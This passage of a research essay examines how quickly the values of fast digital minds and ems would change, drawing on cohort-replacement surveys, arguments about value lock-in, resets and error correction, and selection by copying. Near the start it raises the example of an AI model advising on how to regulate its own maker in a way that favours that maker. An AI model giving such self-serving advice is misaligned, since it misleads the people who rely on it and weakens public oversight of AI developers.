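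A human veto would probably have a similar effect on fast minds, slowing their politics for a while and increasing the pressure for a sudden break. The veto would last longest where humans controlled something hard to replace, such as power stations or chip factories. A human stock exchange would constrain fast minds much less, because they could trade elsewhere.

Humans could avoid being a bottleneck by letting fast AI agents consent on their behalf. Humans would then need to know whose interests the agents served. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that made it, and gets an answer that favours OpenAI.

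### More frequent elections

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Shulman how to stop a government from using a technological revolution during its term to entrench itself. Shulman suggested that countries might hold elections more often when technological change speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold. To keep pace, a four-year term would have to shrink to about five months with a tenfold speed-up, or two weeks with a hundredfold one. He also suggested very rapid judicial review, and rules for military AI that need the support of a large majority. He expects great resistance to such reforms. Wiblin said the United States would probably have to amend its constitution to change its election dates, while in Britain a majority in Parliament could do it.

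Human voters could perhaps cope with an election every five months, but if elections came every two weeks, they would hardly have time to learn about the candidates unless they left most of the work to AI advisers.

Even frequent human elections would be far too rare for fast minds. According to Shulman, democracies avoid coups largely because each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. A party that loses can hope to win the next election. At s = 1,000, the next election would be 4,000 subjective years away with a four-year term and about 400 with a five-month term, and few politicians would wait that long. Fast minds could instead elect their own government every four subjective years, which is every 35 hours in human time. A human who reached an agreement with one government on Monday might then have to start again with its successor on Wednesday.

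## How much human value change comes from generational replacement

Fast minds could elect a new government every 35 hours and still hold the same values they held a subjective century earlier. Human values also often change more slowly than governments, and one explanation is that adults rarely revise them. On this view, people form a lasting outlook when they are young, and a society's average opinion changes mainly because older people die and younger people who grew up in different circumstances replace them. The pace of value change would then depend on births and deaths, and thinking faster would do little to speed it up.

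### The theory of cohorts

The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out this theory in a 1928 essay. He argued that early impressions form people's natural view of the world, which they then use to interpret later experiences. In his view, people born in the same year form an actual generation only if they live through the same upheavals, and even then they may split into groups that respond in opposite ways. *Discourse of Generations* applies these distinctions to same-sex marriage and finds that attitudes changed unevenly within cohorts, depending on people's social position.

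In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder put the theory in a form that survey researchers could test. He defined a cohort as the people in a population who go through the same event, usually birth, in the same period. Its members are still shaped by their youth as they age, so a society can change even if no adult does. In the 1970s the political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied the idea to values. In western Europe, people who had grown up in the prosperity after the Second World War cared more about free speech and a say in government than their elders, who put order and stable prices first. Inglehart thought that people keep valuing most what was scarce when they were young.

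The rival view is that adults keep revising their opinions in response to news, arguments and the people around them. Few researchers doubt that both generational replacement and adult revision happen, so they disagree about how much each contributes.

### Splitting a change in opinion into two parts

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a simple way to estimate the proportions from surveys that put the same question to a fresh sample every year or two. A regression estimates two slopes. One, b, is how much support changes per calendar year among people born in the same year. The other, c, is how much more support there is among people born one year later. Then

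within-life part = b × years between the surveys

replacement part = c × rise in the average birth year

Suppose that surveys in 1980 and 2000 ask whether employers should have to offer paid parental leave. Support rises by 0.3 percentage points a year within each cohort, and each cohort is 0.5 points more favourable than the one born a year before it. The average adult in the first survey was born in 1935 and the average adult in the second in 1953. Change within people's lives adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 points and replacement adds 0.5 × 18 = 9 points, so replacement accounts for 60% of the 15-point rise.

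The sum hides an ambiguity about age. If you know the year and a person's birth year, you also know how old the person is. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, describes the problem as three effects to estimate with only two real variables. Let p be the yearly effect of the times on everybody, a the effect of growing a year older, and k the lasting difference between cohorts born a year apart. The two slopes are then

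b = p + a

c = k − a

If ageing has no effect, k is 0.5 and replacement accounts for most of the change. But the same surveys also fit a society in which ageing lowers support by 0.5 points a year, changing times raise it by 0.8 points a year, and cohorts do not differ. In that society, changing times have raised everyone's support by 16 points, and a two-year rise in the average adult's age has lowered overall support by one point. Researchers cannot use surveys of this kind to tell the two societies apart, so they need other evidence about how ageing affects opinions.

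### Where cohorts explain most of the change

Much of the American evidence comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked adults about their attitudes since 1972. In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) estimated how much of the variation over time in 164 of its questions was associated with birth cohort and how much with survey year. They found fairly durable differences between cohorts on most questions, especially those about values and morality.

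Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders*, compared answers to 43 questions in the mid-1970s and the late 2000s. Generational replacement had made opinion more liberal, while the events of the period had pushed it mildly the other way. Davis called the differences between cohorts the "climate of opinion" and the trends within cohorts the "weather". Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, applied the same terms to 283 questions and found that the climate was still becoming more liberal.

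American opinion on banning communist books from public libraries changed almost entirely through generational replacement. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 42% of Americans supported a ban in 1972, including 55% of those aged 45 or over and 25% of those aged 26 or under. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, but opinion within each of the original birth cohorts had hardly changed, even though the Cold War had ended.

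Replacement also seems to matter in the arts, where critics usually explain change as a response to recent events and innovations. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They attribute 54.7% of the time-related variation to newer cohorts of authors replacing older ones.

Outside the United States, whether opinions change through cohort replacement or within cohorts seems to depend partly on how easily people can talk about the subject. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, used 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They also asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. Most opinions barely moved in four decades. Those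 that did move tended to change through replacement on hard-to-discuss subjects, such as abortion and euthanasia, and within cohorts on easier ones, such as confidence in the courts. The effect was modest. It may arise because people who avoid a subject never learn that others have changed their minds. If so, fast minds would speed up change within cohorts only on subjects that they were willing to discuss.

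### Asking the same people again

None of these surveys followed individuals. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used General Social Survey panels whose members answered the same questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. It covered 183 measures of opinion and behaviour.

If people change their opinions permanently, their second answer best predicts their third, and the first adds no further information. If everyone has a settled outlook and returns to it after brief departures, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and their average predicts it best.

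For example, the survey asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If these changes had all been slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had lastingly changed their minds. This estimate is probably too low. If 37 people had really changed their minds and half of the other 220 repeated the new answer by chance, the total would be 147, and 37 people is still less than 2% of the sample.

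The other questions gave similar results. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures. By their count, less than 1% of people changed lastingly on most measures, and no more than 5% did on any measure. The largest changes were in confidence in the executive branch, and a different president had taken office between interviews. Changes also lasted better when something external supported them, such as membership of a party or church. People over 30 made no detectable lasting change in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

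*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that people settle their outlook before adulthood.

Both studies may make adults look more rigid than they are. The 2020 method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally far in the same direction, as a great change in public morality might. Four years is also a short time in which to observe a lasting change of mind. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panel studies and found that adults do change persistently over their lives, though by little compared with the stable differences between people. Small changes can still add up, because if 1% of adults changed their minds for good every two years, and everyone was equally likely to do so, about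 a quarter would have done it at least once in 60 years of adult life.

### Same-sex relationships

Americans' opinions about gay rights changed quickly within their own lifetimes. The share of adults who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was not wrong at all rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to this rise and attributed 58% of it to change within cohorts and 37% to cohort replacement. The remaining 5% is change that the method's linear trends do not fit. The table gives their estimates for three parts of the period, in percentage points, with the yearly rates calculated from them.

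| Period | Within-life change | Per year | Replacement | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | −0.3 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +0.9 | +4.9 | +0.4 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +1.3 | +8.2 | +0.5 |

Generational replacement raised acceptance steadily, but never by much more than half a point a year. Until 1991 overall acceptance barely changed, because existing cohorts became less accepting at about the same rate. After that, those cohorts became more accepting too. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention several possible causes: campaigners began to base their arguments on civil rights instead of defending themselves on religious grounds, far more Americans knew someone openly gay, and states began to legalise same-sex marriage. They did not test which of these mattered.

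The panels confirm that individuals changed their views lastingly on all six questions about gay rights that Kiley and Vaisey examined, in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that change mainly to replacement. Panels are useful because comparing age groups can mislead. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) notes that support for same-sex marriage among people aged 18 to 34 rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. But about half of the 2014 group had been children in 2006, so the rise combines individual change with replacement.

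The 58% and 37% are not precise. They became 52% and 45% when Kranjac and Wagmiller used all four possible answers instead of two. When they allowed for changes in the population's education, churchgoing, political views and other characteristics, the replacement part shrank by 46%, which suggests that much of the difference between cohorts came from things like longer schooling. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey report a cohort share of about 0.67 for American opinion on homosexuality. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 0.67 is a share of all the variation the model explains, including disagreement between old and young people in the same year, whereas the 37% is a share of the change over time.

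More recent evidence also suggests that generational replacement does not push values steadily in one direction. Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in 30 years but has risen a little since 2020. On abortion, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, published in 2026, finds minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and sharply more conservative around the turn of the century. It then gradually became more liberal until 2022, the most liberal year in the series. Replacement can hardly have caused swings in both directions within a few decades.

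### Science and funerals

The physicist Max Planck believed that even scientists seldom change their minds. He wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up used to it. Others have shortened this to the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report that researchers have found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. They instead studied what happens to ordinary research when a leading figure dies.

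Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software that compares the subject matter of papers, without using information about who wrote or cited them, to group the literature around each scientist's recent work into 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the papers on journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists on age. The two sets of subfields grew at similar rates until the deaths.

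Afterwards, the dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields than the comparison group would suggest. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which offset the collaborators' decline within five years. Their output in the most-cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while their output in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the new authors came from other fields and had not been the dead scientist's rivals. They tackled the subfield's central problems and drew on newer work from outside it.

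The pattern resembles the one Planck described, but his explanation doesn't fit it well. Azoulay and colleagues measured who published what, and their data don't show that the stars had clung to mistaken beliefs. The newcomers mostly added ideas without overturning the old ones. Few of the stars had been in a position to shut others out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three had been journal editors. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, which suggests that outsiders had kept away to avoid competing with someone so dominant. Gatekeeping did seem to matter after a star's death. Outsiders entered less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the funding, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

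If deterrence is the main mechanism, a subfield might open up in the same way when its leading figure retires or moves to another subject as when they die. Planck's account would require the people who believe the old view to die.

### Births, deaths and hours of thought

In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld calls generational replacement inherently slow because older generations must first age and die. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year. Even if every new adult disagreed with the person they replaced, average opinion could move by only 1.7 percentage points a year. Support for banning communist books fell by about 0.4 points a year. This limit doesn't apply when people change their minds, as Americans did about entering World War II after Pearl Harbor.

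For fast minds, the two parts would speed up differently. Let w be the share of a value change that happens within lives, and r the number of times faster than humans that the members of a society replace one another per calendar year. If within-life change keeps pace with thought, the formula for independent causes becomes

speed-up = w × s + (1 − w) × r

The table uses s = 1,000. In the middle column, fast minds turn over no more often than humans do. In the last column, their working lives last 100 subjective years, so they turn over 400 times as fast as humans.

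| Share of change within lives | Turnover at the human rate | Turnover 400 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (close to the case of communist books) | 1 | 400 |
| 5% | 51 | 430 |
| 60% (close to the case of same-sex relations) | 600 | 760 |

In the top row, change depends on births and deaths, not on hours of thought. A society of fast minds in which no one died and few new minds were created would take at least as long as we did to stop wanting to ban books. But this holds only if the theory is almost entirely right. The middle row shows that even if replacement accounts for 95% of value change among humans, the other 5% would produce a fiftyfold speed-up. The same problem arises with the panel results. If 1% of minds lastingly changed an opinion every two subjective years, and each mind was equally likely to change, 99% would have done so at least once within one calendar year.

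The formula probably overstates the effect of speed, because not all change during people's lives comes from thinking. Trust in banks fell after a financial crisis, and people come to see family questions differently once they have children. Kiley and Vaisey also argue that adults reconsider an issue mainly when it has the public's attention, which only a few issues can have at once. The campaign for gay rights had that attention for years and worked largely through argument, personal acquaintance, court cases and votes. Fast minds could do most of that in software. The change in American opinion between 1991 and 2018 would then take them about ten days.

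### Age, experience and the ageing brain

Researchers cannot use human records to separate the effects of experience from those of brain ageing, just as they cannot separate years of thought from calendar years. A woman of 60 has 60 years of experience and a 60-year-old brain, and probably also a settled occupation and old friends who share her opinions. Any of these could explain why her values have stopped changing.

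The possible causes of people's values settling with age would not necessarily occur together in digital minds. An em of a 25-year-old, running at s = 1,000, would have as much experience as a 60-year-old after 13 calendar days. If accumulated experience settles people's values, the em's values would settle within two weeks. If changes in an ageing brain are responsible, they might never settle, because the software need not age as neurons do. If occupations and friendships are responsible, the result would depend on how often the em changed them.

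Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change on 108 measures in the panel data. Only 22 of these showed a clear difference by age, and on eight of the 22, older people changed more. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to think about until their own parents grow old. Older people would not have changed more on these measures if age simply made brains less flexible. This is a small clue that new circumstances, which seem to lead people to reconsider settled questions or consider new ones, also matter. An em's circumstances could change many times in a calendar year.

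## Whether minds that do not die would keep their values

An em could keep working, voting and holding office long after the person it was copied from had died. If values change mainly because older people die, the values of a society of ems might hardly change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that death has always stopped any one set of values or rulers from lasting indefinitely, and that digital minds could escape it. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

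The example runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Someone could keep undying minds from changing.
- Those in power would choose to do so.
- Undying minds would keep their values even if nobody tried to fix them.

Stalin's values would survive if they didn't change on their own, or if he was both able and willing to keep them from changing. But a government made up of copies of Stalin might be divided, since each copy would presumably want to be in charge. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) points out that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

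### The debate about longer human lives

People who write about life extension have had much the same argument about humans. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that nothing new could happen in history without mortality, according to Gutierro Carrasco (2026). The political scientist Francis Fukuyama told the interviewer Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that there would never be social change without generational turnover. He gave Castro and Franco as examples of leaders who had already stayed too long. An article in The Conversation adds that people who lived much longer would need to have fewer children to avoid overpopulation, that people whose moral views formed a century earlier would stay in power, and that society would take longer to notice its moral catastrophes.

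Some of the debate over life extension has little to do with value change. Peter Singer objected in 1991 that the extra years might be less happy than the lives of the new people they displaced. The philosopher John K. Davis's book *New Methuselahs* gives life extension a qualified defence and also deals with overpopulation and equal access, according to Fight Aging!'s *Rejuvenation Biotechnology as a Full Employment Program for Ethicists*.

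In *Fukuyama's Perfectly Horrifying Example*, Caplan replies to Fukuyama that when ageing bosses refuse to give young people a chance, the young open a competing firm, so nobody has to die for them to get one. This is a good reply about business, but a country has only one army, so the young can't start a competing one, and a society that creates few new minds has few young rivals. *How would society change if we cured aging* replies that progress needs more people, and that many rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations. This is relevant to how many ideas a society has, but much less relevant to whether its members change their values.

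Evidence about dictators suggests that ageing limits their rule less than one might think. Sandberg estimated from data on political leaders that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, mainly because most dictators lose power to the people around them. Caplan is more pessimistic about the worst cases. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in 2018 that an unageing Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. Over the 65 years since Stalin's death, that implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34% a year. If the same risk applied to every subjective year, a Stalin at s = 1,000 would have a 3% chance of staying in power for one calendar year.

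Institutions can also replace leaders who are still alive. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes this difference to the regular turnover of leaders under democratic institutions. Digital minds could also adopt term limits, but the same voters would remain.

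### Firms, nations and software

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) objects that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlast any person, he points out, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that individuals change their values during their lives, and that software, though immortal, also changes its values and rots.

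Firms and nations are weak evidence about minds that do not die because their members keep being replaced. A firm that opened in 1850 has replaced its entire staff several times, so the theory of cohorts predicts that its values will have changed. A fair test would need an organisation that had kept the same members for centuries, and none exists.

Succession may explain much of the change Hanson has in mind. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Two years after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping began to open China to private business. Deng was only about eleven years younger than Mao and had been a senior official under him, so China changed course because it had a new leader rather than a new generation in charge.

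Software usually stays the same unless people edit it, but it can still stop being useful. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, gives the example of old applications that fail after a Windows upgrade because nobody has kept them compatible. A mind that nobody edited and that learned nothing might likewise keep its values and become useless.

Hanson uses "rot" in a different sense in *Why Does Software Rot?*, which argues that systems that adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. A mind that had rotted in this way would presumably find it harder to change its values, so rot would change a society's values only when someone replaced old minds with new ones, which is again turnover. Of Hanson's examples, only the one about individuals shows that a mind can change its values without anyone replacing or editing it.

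### Error correction, stored originals and resets

Engineers already know how to keep stored information unchanged for a very long time. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each of three copies has a chance p of getting a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a chance of

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each copy has a 1% chance of error, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, it is wrong about one time in two billion. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that a single meteorite could not damage several at once.

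Engineers could protect a running mind the same way, by breaking its computation into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that the hardware this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. If one lifetime of thought takes 10^24 operations, a thousand lifetimes take 10^27, and the hardware has to grow by only an eighth. Running a mind faster would therefore make random errors only slightly harder to control.

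Error correction ensures only that a program runs as its designers wrote it. A mind that learns can change its values while every bit is correct, much as a healthy person can lose their faith. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several further safeguards, including storing a mind's original version so that it can be consulted later. For example, a digital official whose job is to protect human pensions might come to believe, after a subjective century of budget disputes, that protecting half of each pension is enough. Its employer could then start up the original version to judge whether that is right.

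The original would first have to learn what had happened since, and that might change its mind too. The employer could therefore start several copies of the original and give each the facts of the case in a different order. It would have reason to suspect drift if their verdicts depended on the order, or if a copy that had heard only a fair summary was sure the official had broken a rule. The employer could also reset working officials to a tested state. At s = 1,000, it would have to do this every 8.8 hours to keep them from gaining more than one subjective year of experience.

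Constant resets would make the officials less competent. A version from one calendar year ago would know almost everything it needed about human pensioners but would be a thousand subjective years behind on the laws and quarrels of other fast minds. An employer that feared drift above all could stop its officials from hearing unsettling arguments and, in the extreme case, end philosophy or new technology. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* also mentions "digital resets" as a way to stop certain changes. Doing this to a human mind would raise severe ethical problems, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, though unscrupulous rulers might do it anyway.

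Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could get rid of nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but they admit they cannot rule out every source. Their argument also depends on engineers learning to give AI systems the intended goals. The argument is more convincing for systems designed to be stable than for ems, which would inherit the human tendency to drift.

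### Whether those in power would fix minds

MacAskill expects some people to try to lock in their values, because rulers have often purged their opponents and tried to entrench their own beliefs. He adds that they would not need permanent control at the start, because a government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

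Suppose the government has a 95% chance of succeeding in each of these periods. Thirteen periods cover more than 80,000 years, which is one human lifetime at s = 1,000, and the chance of succeeding in all of them is 51%. If the periods stayed at ten years, the government would need 8,000 successes in a row and would have practically no chance. So the argument works only if a ruler's hold on power keeps improving as fast as the periods lengthen. That might be true of a world government with loyal AI systems, but it is hard to believe of a government with capable rivals abroad.

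Rulers also have less reason to fix their own values than those of their staff, because anyone who fixes their own values gives up the chance to correct a mistake. MacAskill thinks some people would still do it, such as a religious zealot who made himself unable to doubt, and that there could be social pressure to adopt an unshakeable hatred of condemned opinions. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal they could never change. They mention a compromise in which an institution resists all change except from sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

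A society would not be stable if its ruler fixed everyone else's values but remained free to change their own. Finnveden and colleagues discuss one design in which officials always try to do what a central authority wants. If that authority were a single fast mind that changed its opinion about human property, no official would resist, and the new policy could be in force within hours. Fixing a few protections would therefore matter more to humans than fixing the officials' values.

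Hanson doubts that any single power will take over the world in the way MacAskill fears. He worries more about MacAskill's remedy, a long period of reflection under institutions strong enough to limit competition, because such institutions could themselves lock in values. The two agree that concentrated power is dangerous. Whether immortal minds would keep their values seems to depend largely on how concentrated power is.

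### A thousand subjective years of experience

No human has lived beyond 122, so nobody knows how a thousand years of experience would affect a mind. Finnveden and colleagues write that people's values change with hunger and other bodily states, with age, with social pressure, and with new information or arguments. A digital mind could be free of hunger and ageing, but it would still face social pressure and arguments, and both would reach it at digital speed.

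The surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly found that few adults lastingly change any given opinion within a few years. Whether these changes add up over time depends on who makes them and whether they become rarer with experience. The table assumes that everyone starts with the same opinion on some question and that changes of mind in either direction are equally likely. It shows the share of people who still hold that opinion or have returned to it.

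| Who changes their mind | After 60 years | After 1,000 years | After 80,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at 1% every two years | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth of minds, at 10% every two years | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Everyone, at a rate that falls with age | 79% | 60% | 52% |

In the last row, minds start at age 20, and their chance of changing each year is 0.2 divided by their age, or 0.5% at age 40. All three patterns would look much the same in a four-year survey. In the top row, a thousand years of experience remove all of the original agreement. In the middle row, most minds never change, and a thousand years have no more effect than sixty.

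The top row also ends in an even split, so slow changes of mind can destroy a consensus without creating a new one. A new consensus forms only if something pushes opinion in one direction. If minds in the top row were nine times as likely to adopt the new opinion as to give it up, 90% would eventually hold it.

Philosophers writing about very long lives have mostly asked whether they would become boring. Bernard Williams worried that an immortal person would run out of the major projects that make life worth living, such as raising a child or writing a novel. Others reply, according to The Conversation, that people's deepest desires would keep evolving with experience. If they are right, a mind that lived for a thousand years would stay interested in life partly because its values changed.

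### Retirement after a subjective century

Hanson doesn't expect ems to remain useful for a thousand subjective years. He told MIT IDE that the limit is about one century, based on the same reasoning as his view of software. A brain that adapts to one set of tasks gets better at them but worse at learning different ones. Older people, for example, tend to rely on what they know and find new kinds of problems harder. An em's hardware would not age, but its copied brain would still form habits that make new tasks harder to learn.

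If Hanson is right, turnover would return and follow subjective time, but only in jobs, because retired ems would still exist, running more slowly. If the number of jobs stayed constant, there would be 100 retirees for every worker after ten calendar years. Running at human speed, those 100 retirees would together do only a tenth as much thinking as the one worker. But if every mind had one vote, retirees could outvote the workers in every election, so the electorate could be very old even if managers were young.

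Replacing workers would change a society's values only if the new workers had grown up differently from the old ones. Hanson guesses that employers would replace worn-out ems with copies of fresh scans of young humans. Those humans would have grown up in calendar time, so ten sets of ems could come and go in one calendar year and all come from people who had been to school in the same decade. If employers went back to an old scan instead, each replacement would bring back the values of the person in the scan, as a reset does. Turnover would then restore flexibility but slow value change. Ems could form new cohorts in Mannheim's sense only if they spent their youth among other ems.

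### AI systems that are not copies of brains

It is less clear that other AI systems would wear out. Lemire disputes Hanson's general rule with the example of Linux, which Linus Torvalds wrote for one type of personal computer. Programmers have updated it heavily since, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. The web server Apache, named after "a patched server", is still widely used.

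Hanson replies that such systems last because their architecture, the part that is hard to change without changing everything else, happens to suit a stable problem. When the problem calls for a different architecture, people start from scratch. He hasn't changed his mind, and explains in the interview *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) why he thinks large codebases inevitably rot. His reply is plausible, but it makes the length of a working life depend on how well a design fits its task, and it gives no reason to put that length at a subjective century.

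Experiments with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, give both men some support. Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained on one task after another gradually lost the ability to learn. This looks like Hanson's rot. But the networks stayed adaptable if the training procedure kept resetting a small fraction of their least-used units to random values. If a similar treatment worked on much larger systems, their owners would not need to retire them for inflexibility. They might still replace them with better models, at a pace that would depend on progress in AI.

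A treatment that kept a system able to learn could also keep it open to new values. Some researchers hope that engineers could store values separately from everything else the system knows, which might protect them from change. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt this will work. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure, and note that people seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions.

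### Slower per subjective year, faster per calendar year

Suppose now that nobody dies or retires, and that no new minds arrive. Let w again be the share of human value change that happens within lives, and let d be the rate at which undying minds change their values per subjective year, as a fraction of the human within-life rate. Compared with a human society, the fast society's values then change

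w × d times as fast per subjective year

w × d × s times as fast per calendar year

The table uses s = 1,000.

| Share of human value change within lives (w) | Undying minds' rate compared with living humans (d) | Change per subjective year | Change per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | the same | 0.6 times ours | 600 times ours |
| 5% | the same | 0.05 times ours | 50 times ours |
| 5% | one-tenth | 0.005 times ours | 5 times ours |
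| 5% | one-hundredth | 0.0005 times ours | half of ours |

American support for banning communist books fell by 0.4 percentage points a year. If 5% of that fall came from people changing their minds, those changes lowered support by 0.02 points a year. Undying minds that changed at this rate would seem very stubborn to one another, because opinion would move by only two points in a subjective century. But if they ran 1,000 times faster than humans, opinion would still move by 20 points in one calendar year, a change that took Americans about 50 years.

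If digital minds ran 1,000 times as fast as human minds (s = 1,000), the absence of death would make their values change more slowly than ours in calendar time only if it cut change per subjective year to less than a thousandth of the rate in human societies. Minds that kept learning and arguing would probably change more than that, unless experience made them far more rigid than any old person, but minds that someone reset every night might not change at all.

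## Copying and selection as a substitute for generations

Resetting digital minds every night will keep each one's values the same, but their society can still change. If the owners of its computers run more copies of some minds and fewer of others, the values of the most-copied minds will spread, even if no mind dies or changes its opinions.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 computers, each running one digital clerk who decides claims made by humans. On 9,900 of them, the clerk gives claimants the benefit of the doubt. The other 100 clerks read the policy as narrowly as the law allows, which costs the insurer slightly less, so every evening it switches a few computers from generous clerks to strict ones. After a few years, nearly every claimant faces a strict clerk, even though no individual clerk has become stricter.

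Human populations also change this way, though slowly, when some groups have more children than others. The Amish, who have large families and keep most of their children in the church, grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000 today. Their share of the American population rose about eighteenfold, but they are still only about one in 850 Americans.

### How fast a type of mind can spread

Let p be the share of strict clerks and a their advantage in each round of copying, so that a strict clerk leaves 1 + a copies in the next round for every copy that a generous clerk leaves. After one round, the share of strict clerks is

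p × (1 + a) / (1 + a × p)

The sum is easier in odds, meaning the number of strict clerks for each generous one. Every round multiplies the odds by 1 + a, so

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (1 + a)^n

To go from 1% of the population to 99%, strict clerks have to go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, which is a 9,801-fold increase. The number of rounds this takes is

n = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + a)

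With a 1% advantage, n is about 920 rounds, which would take two and a half years at one round a day or 38 days at one an hour. With a 10% advantage, n is about 96 rounds. The last column of the table shows how long the same change would take among humans, with one round every 25 years.

| Advantage per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | One round a day | One round an hour | One round per human generation |
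|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 3 months | 4 days | 2,400 years |
| 1% | 920 | 2.5 years | 38 days | 23,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 25 years | 1 year | 230,000 years |
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 250 years | 10 years | 2.3 million years |

The change is easy to miss at first. With a 1% advantage and daily rounds, strict clerks make up only 9% of the total after seven and a half months, but 91% fifteen months later.

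The speed-up factor s does not appear in any of these formulas. Selection could change a society's values quickly even if digital minds thought no faster than humans, because an owner could copy them every day.

### Using the same computers for different minds

The insurer doesn't have to buy any computers to make this change. Even at the fastest point, it switches only about 25 of its 10,000 computers a day from generous clerks to strict ones. If it instead kept every generous clerk running and put strict clerks only on new computers, it would need 99 times as many computers before strict clerks made up 99% of the total. So although slow hardware construction limits how many minds a society can have, it hardly limits how quickly the society can replace one kind with another.

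Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a complete mind of the newest edition, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. They think economic pressure could lead owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often. Many digital minds might then have a mature outlook despite having existed only briefly, and the average mind might be much younger than the average human worker.

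The same ease of replacement changes the incentives for war. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an army that massacres a human population destroys the economy it wanted to capture. But an attacker who hacked or replaced a population of digital minds and left the hardware intact would take over its production. A country's values could then change completely in a single attack.

### Slow results and control over copying

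An owner who wants to copy the better minds has to find out which ones they are. If a clerk's daily cost to the insurer typically varies by σ, and the two types differ on average by d, the difference will be twice its standard error once the insurer has watched each type for

8 × (σ/d)² clerk-days

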